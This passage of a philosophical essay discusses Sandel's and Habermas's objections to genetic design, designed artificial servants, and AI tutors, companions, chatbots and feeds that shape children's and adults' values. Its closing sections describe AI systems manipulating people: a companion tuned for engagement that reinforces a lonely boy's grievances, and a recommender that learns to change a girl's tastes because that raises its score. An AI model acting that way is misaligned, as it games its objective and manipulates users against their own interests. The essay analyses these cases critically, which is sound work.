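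Many people, then, do share more when they see success as luck, as Sandel supposes. But the luck in these experiments was a lottery. Spectators still let the more productive worker keep more, even though that worker may have been born with quicker fingers or a better memory. They seem to have counted talent as merit, while Sandel's argument depends on people seeing it as luck.

Peter Andre's *Shallow Meritocracy* (2025) gives a further reason for doubt. Andre's experiment randomly offered some workers a lower rate of pay, which discouraged them from working hard. American participants then judged how much money each worker deserved, and they rewarded effort in the same way whatever the rate had been. Some understood that circumstances had shaped the workers' choices, but didn't correct for this because they couldn't be sure what would have happened otherwise. People who make no allowance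 for an unequal pay rate they have just been told about are unlikely to think much about a stranger's genes.

All these participants were judging other people. Winners may find it even harder to see their own luck. In *It's Not Just How the Game Is Played, It's Whether You Win or Lose*, Molina, Bucca and Macy (2019) had people play a card game in which the rules for exchanging cards could favour one side. Winners were more likely than losers to call the game fair, even when the rules had helped them a great deal.

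Together, the experiments support Sandel's argument about obvious luck but cast doubt on it for talent. If most people already treat inborn ability as merit, replacing the natural lottery with design would remove a motive for sharing that is already fairly weak.

### The designed child did not choose either

In *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues say they don't think people would blame someone for lacking talents that parents could buy. Designed children don't choose their genes any more than other children do, and a man whose parents declined an embryo test, or couldn't afford it, did nothing wrong. Sandel could reply that solidarity would suffer if successful people merely believed otherwise. Jefferson and colleagues answer that he gives no evidence that they would form such an obviously false belief.

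They make an exception for adults who refuse a safe enhancement for frivolous reasons. They compare these adults to people who damage their prospects by choosing not to get an education, and think that others could fairly hold them partly responsible. So Sandel's argument applies better to pills than to embryos, although most of his essay is about parents.

Brighouse suggests a more plausible route to the same result, in which people hold the parents responsible instead of the child. A taxpayer could then ask why he should pay for a condition that the parents could have avoided.

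British welfare policy shows that this can happen. From 2017, the government generally stopped paying the child element of its main benefits for a third or later child, arguing that parents on benefits should face the same financial choices as parents who support themselves through work. The children lost the money even though they had chosen nothing. There were exceptions for some twins and for children conceived through rape, because their parents had not chosen to have an extra child. This is the distinction between chance and choice that worries Sandel. But the policy was never universally accepted, and in November 2025 the government announced that it would be scrapped.

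Even if design did weaken solidarity, the benefits might outweigh that loss. Brighouse imagines raising the intelligence of people in the lower part of the distribution without raising everyone else's. He grants that this might weaken solidarity somewhat, but thinks the benefit to those people would justify it. In a comment on the same post, the philosopher Tom Hurka points out that leaving broken bones untreated would also give us a stronger sense of fortune, but nobody would recommend it. Solidarity is meant to help people who are badly off, so it would be perverse to keep them badly off so that others could go on feeling it.

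### Helping without thinking about luck

Hauskeller defends Sandel by connecting solidarity with the gratitude he thinks gifts call for. As Danaher reconstructs the argument, grateful people give without expecting a return. His example is a healthy man with a rare blood type who donates blood because he is thankful for his good fortune. Someone who sells a car, by contrast, expects to be paid and can sue if he isn't.

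Danaher accepts that gratitude encourages generosity, and studies have linked the two. But he thinks that empathy, sympathy and trust can also lead people to give. This seems right, since a passer-by can pull a child out of a canal without first reflecting on how lucky he is to be able to swim. Danaher adds that some of the benefits of solidarity can be achieved in other ways. If paying donors would increase the supply of blood, a patient who needs a transfusion has little reason to prefer that donors give out of solidarity.

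Danaher also suggests using enhancement to strengthen solidarity. *Normal Human Variation* similarly argues that our present level of solidarity is partly the product of arbitrary biological and social factors and might itself be enhanced. Danaher's main example is oxytocin, a hormone that some experiments had linked to trust, but the evidence for it now looks weak. Jefferson and colleagues mention a study in which it increased trust only towards members of a person's own group, whereas a welfare state needs trust that extends beyond such groups. A large replication in 2020 failed to confirm the original effect. Keeping a gratitude diary, which Danaher also mentions, seems more likely to work.

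Kamm's objection concerns duties, not feelings. She denies that a duty to aid has to rest on luck. Mountain rescuers go out for a climber who ignored the weather forecast, and hospitals treat smokers. They may think these people were foolish, and might even charge them, but they don't leave them to die. If we owe help to people whose own choices put them in danger, we surely owe it to a woman whose parents turned down a test.

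The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson goes further in a 1999 article, which an IEET essay recommends as a starting point for thinking about enhancement and justice. She attacks luck egalitarianism, the view that justice requires compensating people for bad luck but not for bad choices. She argues that such a policy abandons the reckless and insults the people it helps, because the state has to tell them it is paying them for being untalented. Anderson would instead guarantee everyone what they need to live as an equal citizen. On her view, a disabled man has a claim to a ramp because he is a citizen who needs to get into the building, and nobody has to ask how he became disabled.

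Sandel discusses Anderson's criticism sympathetically in *The Tyranny of Merit*, but it is in tension with his earlier essay. If solidarity depends on successful people remembering that others were unlucky, it may come with pity. If it depends on equal citizenship, genetic design threatens it much less, because designed and undesigned people can both be equal citizens. *Enhancement, hybris, and solidarity* (2019) also objects that Sandel relies on a traditional idea of solidarity with little room for individual differences. The best remaining version of his argument is that a sense of shared luck makes it easier for people to do what they owe one another anyway.

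### When a model predicts who will be ill

AI strengthens the argument about information, because it can estimate risks without a genetic test. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, trained on the health records of about 400,000 people in Britain, that uses a person's medical history to estimate their risk of more than 1,000 diseases. *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicted 130 conditions with reasonable accuracy from recordings of a single night's sleep. Neither group built its model for insurers, but an insurer could make good use of such predictions.

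The law has mostly dealt with genes. In 2004, Sandel mentioned a Senate vote to prohibit genetic discrimination in health insurance. Congress passed such a law in 2008, but it does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Australia's government introduced a bill in November 2025 to stop life insurers from using genetic test results against their customers. Rules like these would do little for a woman whose sleep recordings or prescriptions reveal the same risk. The European Union's AI Act is broader because it classifies AI systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance as high-risk, whatever data they use.

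Adverse selection arises when customers know more than insurers, and AI could also reverse that imbalance. O'Neill noted in passing that insurers might know things about their customers and not disclose them. Good models could make this common, and a man might first suspect a heart problem when he sees the price of his life insurance. Because lenders often require such insurance for a mortgage, the prediction could also keep him from buying a house.

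But prediction can also reduce the losses by allowing early treatment. In the example of the 1,000 people, treatment might lower the high-risk half's risk from 10% to 6%. If insurers then charged each half separately, the high-risk people would pay 6,000 each, the same as before anyone was tested, and the others would pay 2,000. In a compulsory pool, everyone would pay 4,000. When doctors can't prevent a disease, as with Huntington's today, predicting it only redistributes the cost. So the case for compulsory insurance is strongest for illnesses that doctors can predict but not prevent.

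### Incomes that come from owning AI

Sandel's argument about talent assumes that the market pays people for their talent. If AI systems take over much of the work of lawyers and programmers, people may earn less from talent and more from owning the systems or the data centres that run them. Incomes would then depend less on the natural lottery and more on inheritance and the timing of investments.

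On Sandel's premise, this should help solidarity, because someone who inherited shares in an AI company has a weaker claim to be self-made than a surgeon has. But many Americans in Almås's experiment let a lottery winner keep everything. An early investor can also justify his gains by calling his luck foresight, and the winners of the card game thought it was fair when they had much less reason to think so.

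The insurance example may be a better guide. Many workers don't yet know whether AI will raise their wages or make their skills worthless, so they have a selfish reason to agree now on a scheme that shares the gains and losses. Once it is clear who has won, the winners will be in the position of the low-risk half after the test. Some people are already in that position because they own large stakes in AI companies, so even today self-interest wouldn't be enough to get everyone to agree. But agreement will probably become harder as the uncertainty disappears.

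Sandel doubts that sharing the money would be enough. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Is AI Productivity Worth Our Humanity?* (2025), a June podcast episode, he responded to the promise that AI will bring cheap goods and a high income for everyone. He argued that AI could deepen inequality, and that people who lose the role in society that work gives them lose more than income. He also asked whether democracy can survive if productivity becomes its only goal. The programme compared this promise with that of globalization, which was also supposed to make everyone richer but hollowed out industrial towns. In an interview described by the Berggruen Institute's *Michael Sandel Interview in Project Syndicate*, Sandel and the economist Daron Acemoglu traced political disillusionment to inequality and the dominance of market values in public life.

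A monthly payment funded by taxes on AI companies would be an act of solidarity, since its funders would share the cost of other people's bad luck. But it could leave recipients feeling that nobody needs them. This concern comes from *The Tyranny of Merit*, where Sandel argues that people want to contribute to the common good and to have others recognize their contribution.

An experiment supports this worry. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, offered Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh either paid work or a similar amount of cash without work. Work improved their mental wellbeing much more than cash did. About two-thirds of those who had been working said they were willing to continue for a week without pay.

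Danaher takes the other side on this question too. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work is bad for many people and getting worse, and that we should welcome a future in which we don't need jobs. The refugees are not a counterexample, because they had very little else to do in the camp. A retired nurse who looks after her grandchildren and runs a choir has no employer, but plenty of people would miss her if she stopped. Sandel's worry would apply to her only if AI also took over caring for the grandchildren and running the choir, or if her neighbours came to respect only people who earn a salary.

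## Habermas on being the author of one's own life

Sandel worries mainly about parents and society, whereas Habermas starts with the designed child. He made his case in a long lecture at Marburg in 2001, according to Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?*. The lecture, *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, became the main essay of *The Future of Human Nature*. In January 2002 he added a postscript answering critics, some of whom he had met at a colloquium led by the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Thomas Nagel.

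Habermas uses "authorship" to mean a person's standing as the source of her own aims and of the life she makes from them. An author can make her talents and upbringing her own and answer for what she does with them, even though she created neither. He fears that a designed person may lose this standing, even if she is healthy and her parents love her.

### The grown and the made

Habermas argues that in everyday life we treat things that grow differently from things we make. A carpenter imposes a plan on wood, but a farmer, doctor or breeder has to work with the way a living thing regulates itself. The closer the living thing is to us, the more this care for how it works becomes a kind of respect. Someone who edits an embryo's genes to improve a healthy child brings the carpenter's attitude to the beginning of a human life, which starts to blur the distinction between what grows and what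 we make.

By this standard, embryo selection looks more like breeding than carpentry, since the parents pick from what chance has produced. Habermas still objects to it because the parents choose by their own criteria and discard the other embryos. He describes the genetic designer as combining a breeder's goal with an engineer's methods.

Habermas takes part of this analysis from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who pointed out that even a genetic engineer only intervenes in a process that carries on without him and that he cannot reverse, rather than building an organism. Jonas concluded that genetic engineering gives the living power over later generations, who cannot defend themselves, and he called the result "the future bondage of the living to the dead".

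Every generation limits the next one's choices to some extent, for instance by running up debts or building motorways. Descendants can pay off a debt or tear up a road, but they may be unable to remove a gene from their own cells. *The Future of Human Nature in a Post-human World* interprets Habermas's position as the outcome of a close dialogue with Jonas. But Habermas finds talk of one generation's power over another too abstract. Under liberal eugenics, individual parents would make the choices, so he looks at what happens between one designer and one child.

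### A beginning that nobody controls

The philosopher Helmuth Plessner distinguished being a body from having one. A girl running for a bus is her body, but when a doctor shows her an X-ray of her ankle, she sees the ankle as something she has. Habermas thinks that being a body comes first, and that we learn to view it from the outside only later. If the girl discovers that her parents ordered some of her traits, she may begin to see her body as they saw it, as a product.

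Habermas immediately doubts that this would happen to everyone. He asks why people should not get used to the idea and say "so what?", and he thinks the outside view is unlikely to take over. He seems right, since a man with an artificial hip knows that a factory made part of him but doesn't think about that when he walks.

Habermas then explains where a person's sense of freedom comes from. The political theorist Hannah Arendt used "natality" for the human capacity to begin something new, which she traced to birth, because each child is a newcomer who can act in ways nobody expected. Habermas adds that a person needs a starting point that precedes her upbringing. If she were only the product of her parents, her school and her language, she could not tell what she is from what other people have done to her. Her body is that starting point, because its origins precede all these influences.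 We experience our freedom, he writes, with reference to "something which, by its very nature, is not at our disposal".

Habermas allows that this beginning could come from God as well as from nature, as long as no other person controlled it, so it does not have to be absolutely unbidden in Kahane's sense. Believers and atheists can therefore both accept this argument.

It is less clear that anyone needs such a beginning to feel free. Habermas admits that Arendt's description does not prove this, and says in the postscript that the connection still "demands a more penetrating analysis". People seem to feel free when they think about what to do and then do it, and they rarely think about their own conception when they do so.

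### Sharing authorship with a designer

Suppose parents edit an embryo for musical talent because they want a violinist. As their daughter grows up, she finds that they expect her to become one. If she comes to love the violin, she makes the aim her own, and Habermas sees no loss of authorship. But if she wants to be a farmer, she has a talent that her parents gave her for a purpose she rejects, and she can't undo the edit. She may feel that she shares the authorship of her life with her parents, who made their choice before she could respond to it. Since parents cannot know whether their daughter will share their aim, Habermas thinks they should not take the risk.

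Defenders of liberal eugenics say that genetic enhancement is much like the music lessons ambitious parents have always given their children. Habermas answers that upbringing works through reasons. A father who makes his daughter practise the violin may believe that music will make her happy. He can talk to her, even if she is still too young to follow his reasons, and at sixteen she can tell him he was wrong and quit. Habermas thinks that even neurotic fixations can yield to such re-examination in psychoanalysis. He counts an influence as contestable when the person can later examine the reasons behind it and break away, but he calls a genetic program "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact".

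But the designed daughter can argue with her father too. Habermas says so himself in the postscript, where a young person demands to know why his designer gave him one talent and not another. He can't change the talent by arguing about it, though people can sometimes change the effects of their upbringing this way. A woman who realizes that her fear of failure comes from her father's scolding may find that the fear weakens, whereas learning why she is tall won't change her height. So Habermas's distinction works well for fears, beliefs and ambitions, which depend partly on what we think of them. It works badly for the effects of childhood malnutrition, which come from upbringing but can't be undone by thinking about them.

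The postscript takes up a harder example, a tennis champion whose parents drilled her before she was old enough to accept or refuse. As an adult she may have wanted a completely different life. Habermas supposes, for the sake of argument, that such training is as irreversible as a genetic intervention. If so, he says, we can criticize both on the same grounds, and parents can't use one to excuse the other. Sandel responded similarly to the comparison between genes and tutoring.

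The reply is consistent, but it changes Habermas's objection. It replaces the distinction between genes and upbringing with one between influence that a person can later contest and influence that fixes the course of her life without her say, whether it comes from a laboratory, a tennis coach or an AI tutor.

### Never changing places

Habermas's worry about equality would remain even if the daughter loved the violin. He thinks people can treat each other as moral equals only if no one depends on anyone else irreversibly. A child depends on her parents at first, but she grows up, and one day she may look after them. They will always be the ones who begot her, but this concerns only the fact that she exists. A genetic designer also decides what she will be like, and she can never reverse that relationship because, as Habermas puts it, the product cannot "draw up a design for its designer".

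Habermas worries that a designed person might think less of herself. He does not predict that other people would look down on her. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher had pointed out that children conceived by IVF have grown up without losing anyone's respect, and Habermas agrees that society could accept designed people as equals.

Habermas thinks a democracy could not restore the balance by letting citizens vote on which traits parents may choose. In his view, a law that committed everyone to particular improvements would invade their private lives, while a law that only permitted improvements would leave the parents responsible for what they chose.

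However, the inability to change places cannot be enough to make people unequal. Parents who emigrate may choose their daughter's first language, which will affect how she thinks and speaks for the rest of her life. She can never give them a first language in return, but nobody concludes that this makes her unequal to them. Habermas could reply that she can use the language to answer back. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument about equality depend on contestability, just as the argument about authorship does.

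### Presumed consent

A doctor who repairs a gene that causes a fatal disease also makes an irreversible choice for someone who cannot consent. Habermas allows the repair because the doctor treats the embryo as the person it will become, and can presume that this person would agree. The presumption covers only "evils which are unquestionably extreme and likely to be rejected by all". Habermas still allows some improvements, since he thinks strengthening the immune system is compatible with the aims of medicine.

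Presumed consent fits gene editing better than the embryo selection that clinics now sell. A child whose genes doctors have repaired can later confirm that she is glad they did it. Selection replaces an embryo instead of curing it, and the rejected embryo never becomes a person who could agree. Habermas writes "I am not sure myself" about whether parents who select against a terrible disease are acting as a doctor would.

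Birnbacher thinks parents can presume a child's consent to a better memory as well as to health. He sees no reason why anyone would later object to having more of a general ability that is as useful to a farmer as to a violinist. Habermas replies that parents cannot know whether such an ability will benefit their child. A person who cannot forget may suffer for it, and a very intelligent child may provoke envy or be consumed by ambition. Even a mild physical handicap might turn out to be an advantage. All this is possible, but parents face the same uncertainty when they choose a school. The uncertainty also gives them little reason to prefer the natural lottery, since unchosen genes can turn out just as badly.

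Kavoulakos points out in *Ruptured formalism* that enhancement might increase autonomy, and that a morality based only on autonomy could then make enhancement a duty. He thinks this is why Habermas needs what Habermas calls species ethics, humanity's shared understanding of itself as made up of free and equal persons. Habermas argues that ordinary morality depends on this understanding, but admits that appeals to it lack the compelling force of strict moral reasons.

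Kavoulakos also objects that Habermas presents a historical achievement as a feature of the species. This seems fair, because few medieval serfs probably thought of themselves as their lord's equals. A recent ideal can still be worth protecting, but Habermas then has to show that genetic design would threaten it.

### Does Habermas rely on genetic determinism?

Critics often accuse Habermas of genetic determinism, the belief that genes settle what a person becomes. Morar (2015), in *An Empirically Informed Critique of Habermas' Argument from Human Nature*, counts about twenty places in the book that describe a child as "programmed", and only one in which Habermas defends himself against the charge. There Habermas argues that knowing they were designed is what matters for the person, however much or little the genes do, and writes that "The change would take place in the mind". A daughter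 who learns that her parents tried to design a mathematician might feel burdened even if the attempt had no effect.

Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, defends Habermas by reading him as asking what kind of people we want to be, and whether we want parents to have the choice of genetic design at all. Habermas can ask that without knowing how strongly genes influence character. But Wienmeister sees that this creates a new problem. If the strength of the influence doesn't matter, Habermas can't easily argue that irreversibility makes genetic design worse than upbringing. If it does matter, he needs evidence about what genes do to a person's identity.

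In the postscript, Habermas says that his argument works only if the chosen genes narrow the range of lives open to the child. He avoids the crude view that genes decide everything, but his argument still requires them to have a substantial effect. The embryo selection sold today doesn't have one. A girl whose parents chose her from five embryos, for a gain of one to three IQ points, might feel that they deserve the credit for her cleverness, but they could reassure her by showing her how small the gain was.

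There is little evidence about how such children feel. Morar points to IVF and to sex selection for non-medical reasons, which do not seem to have had the psychological effects Habermas fears. But most IVF parents are just trying to have a baby, so their children have no design to resent. And Morar concedes that choosing between embryos is different from altering one, and that nobody knows how a person would react to discovering that her own genes had been edited.

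In the most recent full reassessment, *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?*, Hockings (2024) finds promise in the argument from autonomy but shifts its focus from one person's reaction to her genes to how a future society might bring up its children. If teachers and relatives all expected a child to live up to her design, she could find it hard to become her own person even if the design had little effect. This version of the argument depends less on genetics, but it also becomes a prediction about society. Hockings thinks autonomy is too narrow a basis for judging these technologies and recommends a precautionary approach that draws on the rest of Habermas's social theory.

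### Sandel's objection that no one chooses her genes

Nagel and Thomas McCarthy raised a point with Habermas much like Sandel's. They asked why a person's moral standing should depend on whether her genes came from nature and her parents' choice of partner or from a designer's decision.

Habermas agrees that unchosen genes restrict people too, but he is troubled by dependence on another person's will. A man who is snowed in and a man whose neighbour has locked him in can walk about the same rooms, but only the second is under someone's power. Pugh (2015), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, argues that many liberal critics have misconstrued Habermas's claims, and Sandel's objection does seem to miss this distinction.

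The comparison also shows a weakness in Habermas's position. The neighbour can still decide when to unlock the door, but parents who edited their daughter as an embryo have no further power over her genes, so they can't threaten to change her again, though she can blame them for the original edit.

Habermas notes, like Sandel, that in a society with gene editing even undesigned children could blame their parents, since their genes would also result from something their parents did or failed to do. So a couple who left everything to chance could not give their daughter a beginning for which no one was answerable. If she needs such a beginning to feel free, she cannot have it once the technology is available.

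In his 2007 book, Sandel agrees with Habermas that our freedom is connected with a beginning nobody controls. But he thinks this supports his own idea of giftedness better than it supports a liberal principle of autonomy.

### Reversible, secret and total design

Dworkin tested Habermas's argument by supposing that the designed person could painlessly reverse the intervention. Habermas agrees that his objection would then disappear, which shows that he is not defending nature as something sacred.

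If the designed person never learned that she had been designed, she could not feel any conflict with her parents' intentions. Habermas answers that parents who hid such an important fact would be deceiving her as well as designing her. That is true, but it doesn't explain how the design itself would harm her, since the harm he describes depends on her knowing that she was designed.

The choice may also determine who the child is. Habermas thinks that a boy cannot seriously complain that his parents selected a boy, because he cannot look back to a time when he was neither male nor female and might have become a girl. Embryo selection raises a similar problem for every trait, because it is hard to say that a choice made a child worse off if she would not exist without it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

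Habermas replies that other people can object on behalf of someone who cannot. He gives the example of a Golem, the artificial man of Jewish legend, whose maker determines everything about him. The Golem has no self apart from the design, so he cannot say how he would have preferred to be. Habermas still thinks the maker did wrong, because nobody may use their own idea of a good life to decide what opportunities another person will have.

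### An artificial person who loves laundry

In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a machine that can make an artificial person, a being with the same moral standing as a human, at the push of a button. The buyer can specify almost any desires for her. One button produces someone who gets as much pleasure from clean, folded laundry as we get from a fine meal. Petersen argues that it may be permissible to press it, though he sometimes feels that there is something "ethically fishy" about the idea.

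Petersen imagines that evolution might, in the distant future, produce humans born with a much stronger love of art or science. We would not call them less free than ourselves. If the machine made an exact duplicate of one now, he sees no reason why the duplicate should be less free. He thinks that if the origin of a love of art doesn't matter, neither does the origin of a love of laundry. An artificial person made to love laundry could still reflect on her desire and reject it, as Gandhi overcame his hunger, and it would then be wrong to make her go on working. If she still wanted to work but nudity came into fashion and there was no laundry left to do, Petersen thinks we would owe it to her to dirty some clothes for her to wash.

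Habermas could deny that the duplicate has the same standing as the original, because on his view authorship and equality depend partly on a person's relations with others. Similarly, a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery because of how it was made. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, also thinks that history matters, and uses an example from Alfred Mele in which a dean hypnotizes an easygoing student so that her mind matches a hard-working student's. The two are then psychologically alike, but only the hypnotized student has lost autonomy. Petersen can answer that the dean overrode desires the student already had, while the artificial person never had any other desires.

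It is hard to see how a person designed to want only to do laundry loses authorship of her life. Habermas locates that loss in a possible conflict between a person's own plans and her designer's intentions, but she has no plans of her own. The more thoroughly her makers design her, the less likely she is to object, so the authorship argument gets weaker as their control increases.

The symmetry argument does apply to her, because her makers chose her desires and she can never choose theirs. But the same would be true if they had made her love sculpture, or had given her many interests and let her find her own way. A human child can start with genes that nobody chose, whereas somebody has to decide how an artificial person starts out. Even if her makers picked her desires at random, they would have to decide which desires to include. So the symmetry argument, taken strictly, rules out making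 artificial persons at all.

The philosopher Maciej Musiał comes close to accepting this. *The Ethics of Designing People* (2019), a post on Danaher's blog, discusses Musiał's version of Habermas's argument that designing someone from scratch makes her a product rather than a person. Bales disagrees. He doubts he would be less autonomous if a god had designed him, and thinks makers can preserve a person's autonomy if they choose her goals for her own good and leave her a lot of freedom in pursuing them.

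Bales objects to making willing servants. In the purest kind of servant, every desire depends on someone else's. She wants to vacuum, for example, only because a human wants a clean room. Bales thinks this shows a lack of self-respect, and that people who create her this way fail to respect her as an agent. Someone who loves clean laundry for its own sake is a milder case, because her desire doesn't refer to anyone else's wishes. But Bales would still object if this person's makers gave her that desire to suit themselves and left her unable to give it up.

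This is more plausible than a ban on all artificial persons, and it also helps with the non-identity problem. Petersen points out that the laundry lover would not exist if her makers had chosen differently, so it is hard to see how they could have wronged her. Bales replies that a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery act wrongly, even if the child is better off as a slave than never existing. Habermas could say the same about the maker of the Golem.

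Chomanski (2019), in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?*, also thinks it is unethical to create such servants, but objects to the makers' attitude. Even if the servant kept her autonomy and suffered no overall harm, her makers would be manipulative, because they would be too ready to arrange another person's choices to suit themselves. This objection is closer to Sandel's than to Habermas's. In a later article, Chomanski argues that creating artificial servants may well be immoral, but that the criminal law should not prevent it, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile.

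Habermas's concession about reversible design suggests a less drastic rule than a ban. The makers of an artificial person could give her the ability to change her own desires, though humans cannot change their genes. But if she wanted only to do laundry, she would have no reason to use that ability. She would also need other interests to weigh against the laundry and a real opportunity to live differently. Her makers could not avoid these requirements by presuming her consent. She would certainly agree to her design if asked, but only because they had given her the desires that made her agree.

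## AI in upbringing and in the shaping of preferences

Nobody can yet order a child who loves laundry. But AI systems already talk to children and choose what they watch. If such a system helps to form a girl's wants, her later approval of it may prove as little as the laundry lover's. Habermas's idea that she should be the author of her own life suggests three questions about any influence on her:

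1. Does it work through reasons that she can examine and reject?
2. Can she find out that it is happening?
3. Can she undo its effects?

Gene editing does badly on the first and third questions, as Habermas argued. AI needs a separate answer for each use.

### A tutor that explains itself

Suppose an AI tutor tells a thirteen-year-old girl to spend another week on fractions because they cause most of her mistakes in algebra. She can look at the mistakes, disagree and ask for algebra instead. She can contest this advice more easily than much human teaching, since a teacher with thirty pupils rarely has time to explain every exercise.

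The tutor passes the test only if the reason it gives is the real one. If the company has tuned it to keep pupils on the app, the point about fractions may be true but not be the reason the girl got another week of exercises. Teachers sometimes hide their reasons too, but a girl who has known her teacher for a year has a fair chance of guessing them.

A chatbot can also change what people value without arguing for anything. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people who faced real dilemmas. Some discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. The chatbots were told not to recommend an action or promote any value. Even so, people who had talked to one put more weight on personal interests, relative to social ones, than those who read the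 list, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost vanished by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. People's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how much their values shifted.

One such conversation probably does little harm. But a tutor may talk to a girl on most school days for years, and the experiment can't show whether small shifts in the same direction would add up or keep fading.

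The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with AI models that argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. In a follow-up a month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. Personalizing the arguments added less than half a percentage point. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2025, so current ones may be more persuasive.

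Facts persuaded people more than psychological tricks did, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One model, when told to use facts, made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, too many for anyone to check in nine minutes. The models influenced people by giving them reasons, but people had little chance to examine those reasons at the time. They did at least know that they had heard an argument, and could check it later.

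People may not notice when a chatbot changes their moral views. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who works badly. A chatbot then tried to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 on a 9-point scale, and was 7.0 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that had avoided moral discussion.

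The sample was small, and the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. The control ratings started near the middle, so they can't show whether this drift explains the result. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out, but an experiment that pushed people away from the middle would be more convincing.

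### A companion that adapts to a lonely child

A twelve-year-old boy with few friends talks to an AI companion every evening. It remembers what he told it last week and never gets tired of him. Suppose it also adapts its replies to keep him talking, and he talks longest when it agrees that his classmates are unkind. After a year he may think much worse of them, although nobody wanted him to.

This influence hardly works through reasons, but a lot of human friendship doesn't either. A boy may take up skateboarding because his friend skates, without hearing any argument for it. Habermas makes upbringing sound more like a discussion than it usually is. The important difference between a friend and an AI is that the friend has a life of his own. He gets bored of the boy's complaints about his classmates, or says that one of them is all right, and the boy can change his friend's mind too.

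The boy can easily discover that he is talking to a machine, but not that it has learned to encourage his complaints. Even if he deletes it, he can't get back a year in which he might have made friends.

The largest recent survey does not show how often this happens. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes the survey, which Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital conducted among about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey could not show whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI makes them lonelier, or something else explains both. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI has not replaced friends for most of them.

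Moen's *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), a review on an app maker's website, cites a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which lonelier people turned to chatbots more and heavier use predicted more loneliness. One attraction may be that companions are easy to confide in. In a survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organization, most young people who had an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

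In the Gallup study, young people who scroll through posts when they feel lonely found this about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. But strong in-person friendships were associated with less loneliness, while the quality of online-only friendships had no comparable association. If a company tuned an AI companion to how much better the boy says he feels each night, the companion could score well for years while he stayed lonely.

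Companion chatbots have been common for only a few years, so nobody can have followed children who grew up with them well into adulthood. Social media has a longer record, which gives some reason not to assume harm. In a three-year study of 653 teenagers, Hales's *Social Media and Teen Self-Esteem* found that early use was associated with higher self-esteem among girls and was not associated with less time with friends. But unlike companion chatbots, social media mostly connects teenagers with other people. A child's home may also matter more than either technology. According to Век's *Что влияет на благополучие молодёжи* (2026), a Russian report on the Gallup study, family finances, safety at home and close relationships had the strongest links to how young people rated their lives.

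### A feed that shifts taste unnoticed

The order of posts in a feed can by itself change how people feel, even though only the posts, and not their order, may contain arguments. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 American users of X to install a browser extension. The extension left their feeds unchanged for three days, then spent seven days moving hostile political posts down some people's feeds and inserting more of them into others'.

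Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Compared with the control groups, people who saw less hostility felt 2.1 degrees warmer, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of growing hostility between American parties. Yet 74% of participants said they noticed no impact on their experience. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted.

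The friendlier feed fails Habermas's test just as the more hostile one does, because it changed people without giving them reasons and mostly without their noticing. Many people would still prefer the friendlier feed. Leaving the feed alone would not have spared them hidden influence, since X was already ranking the posts they saw. A setting that let them choose how much hostility to see would do better on the test, whether they chose more or less.

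### When a system changes what people like

The extension changed people's feelings because researchers designed it to. A recommender can also learn to change people's tastes when nobody wants it to, because the new tastes raise its score.

Suppose a feed shows a girl one video each evening for ten evenings, and its score is her total enjoyment. At first she gets 6 points of enjoyment from an astronomy video and 2 from a prank video. Three evenings of pranks would change her taste, so that she gets 9 points from a prank video and 1 from an astronomy video. The feed scores 10 × 6 = 60 if it serves her original taste by showing only astronomy, and 3 × 2 + 7 × 9 = 69 if it shows only pranks.

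Steering her towards pranks scores worse for six evenings, draws level on the seventh and then pulls ahead. A system that optimizes over a long enough period will therefore steer her. It only needs enough data to learn that this sequence of videos scores well, and can do so without a concept of taste.

Whether this was good for her depends on which of her tastes we use to judge it. Suppose that if she had seen plenty of both kinds and thought about them, she would rate astronomy at 5 and pranks at 3:

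| Taste used to judge | Ten astronomy videos | Ten prank videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her taste each evening | 60 | 69 |
| Her taste at the start | 60 | 20 |
| Her taste after the pranks | 10 | 90 |
| Her taste on reflection | 50 | 30 |

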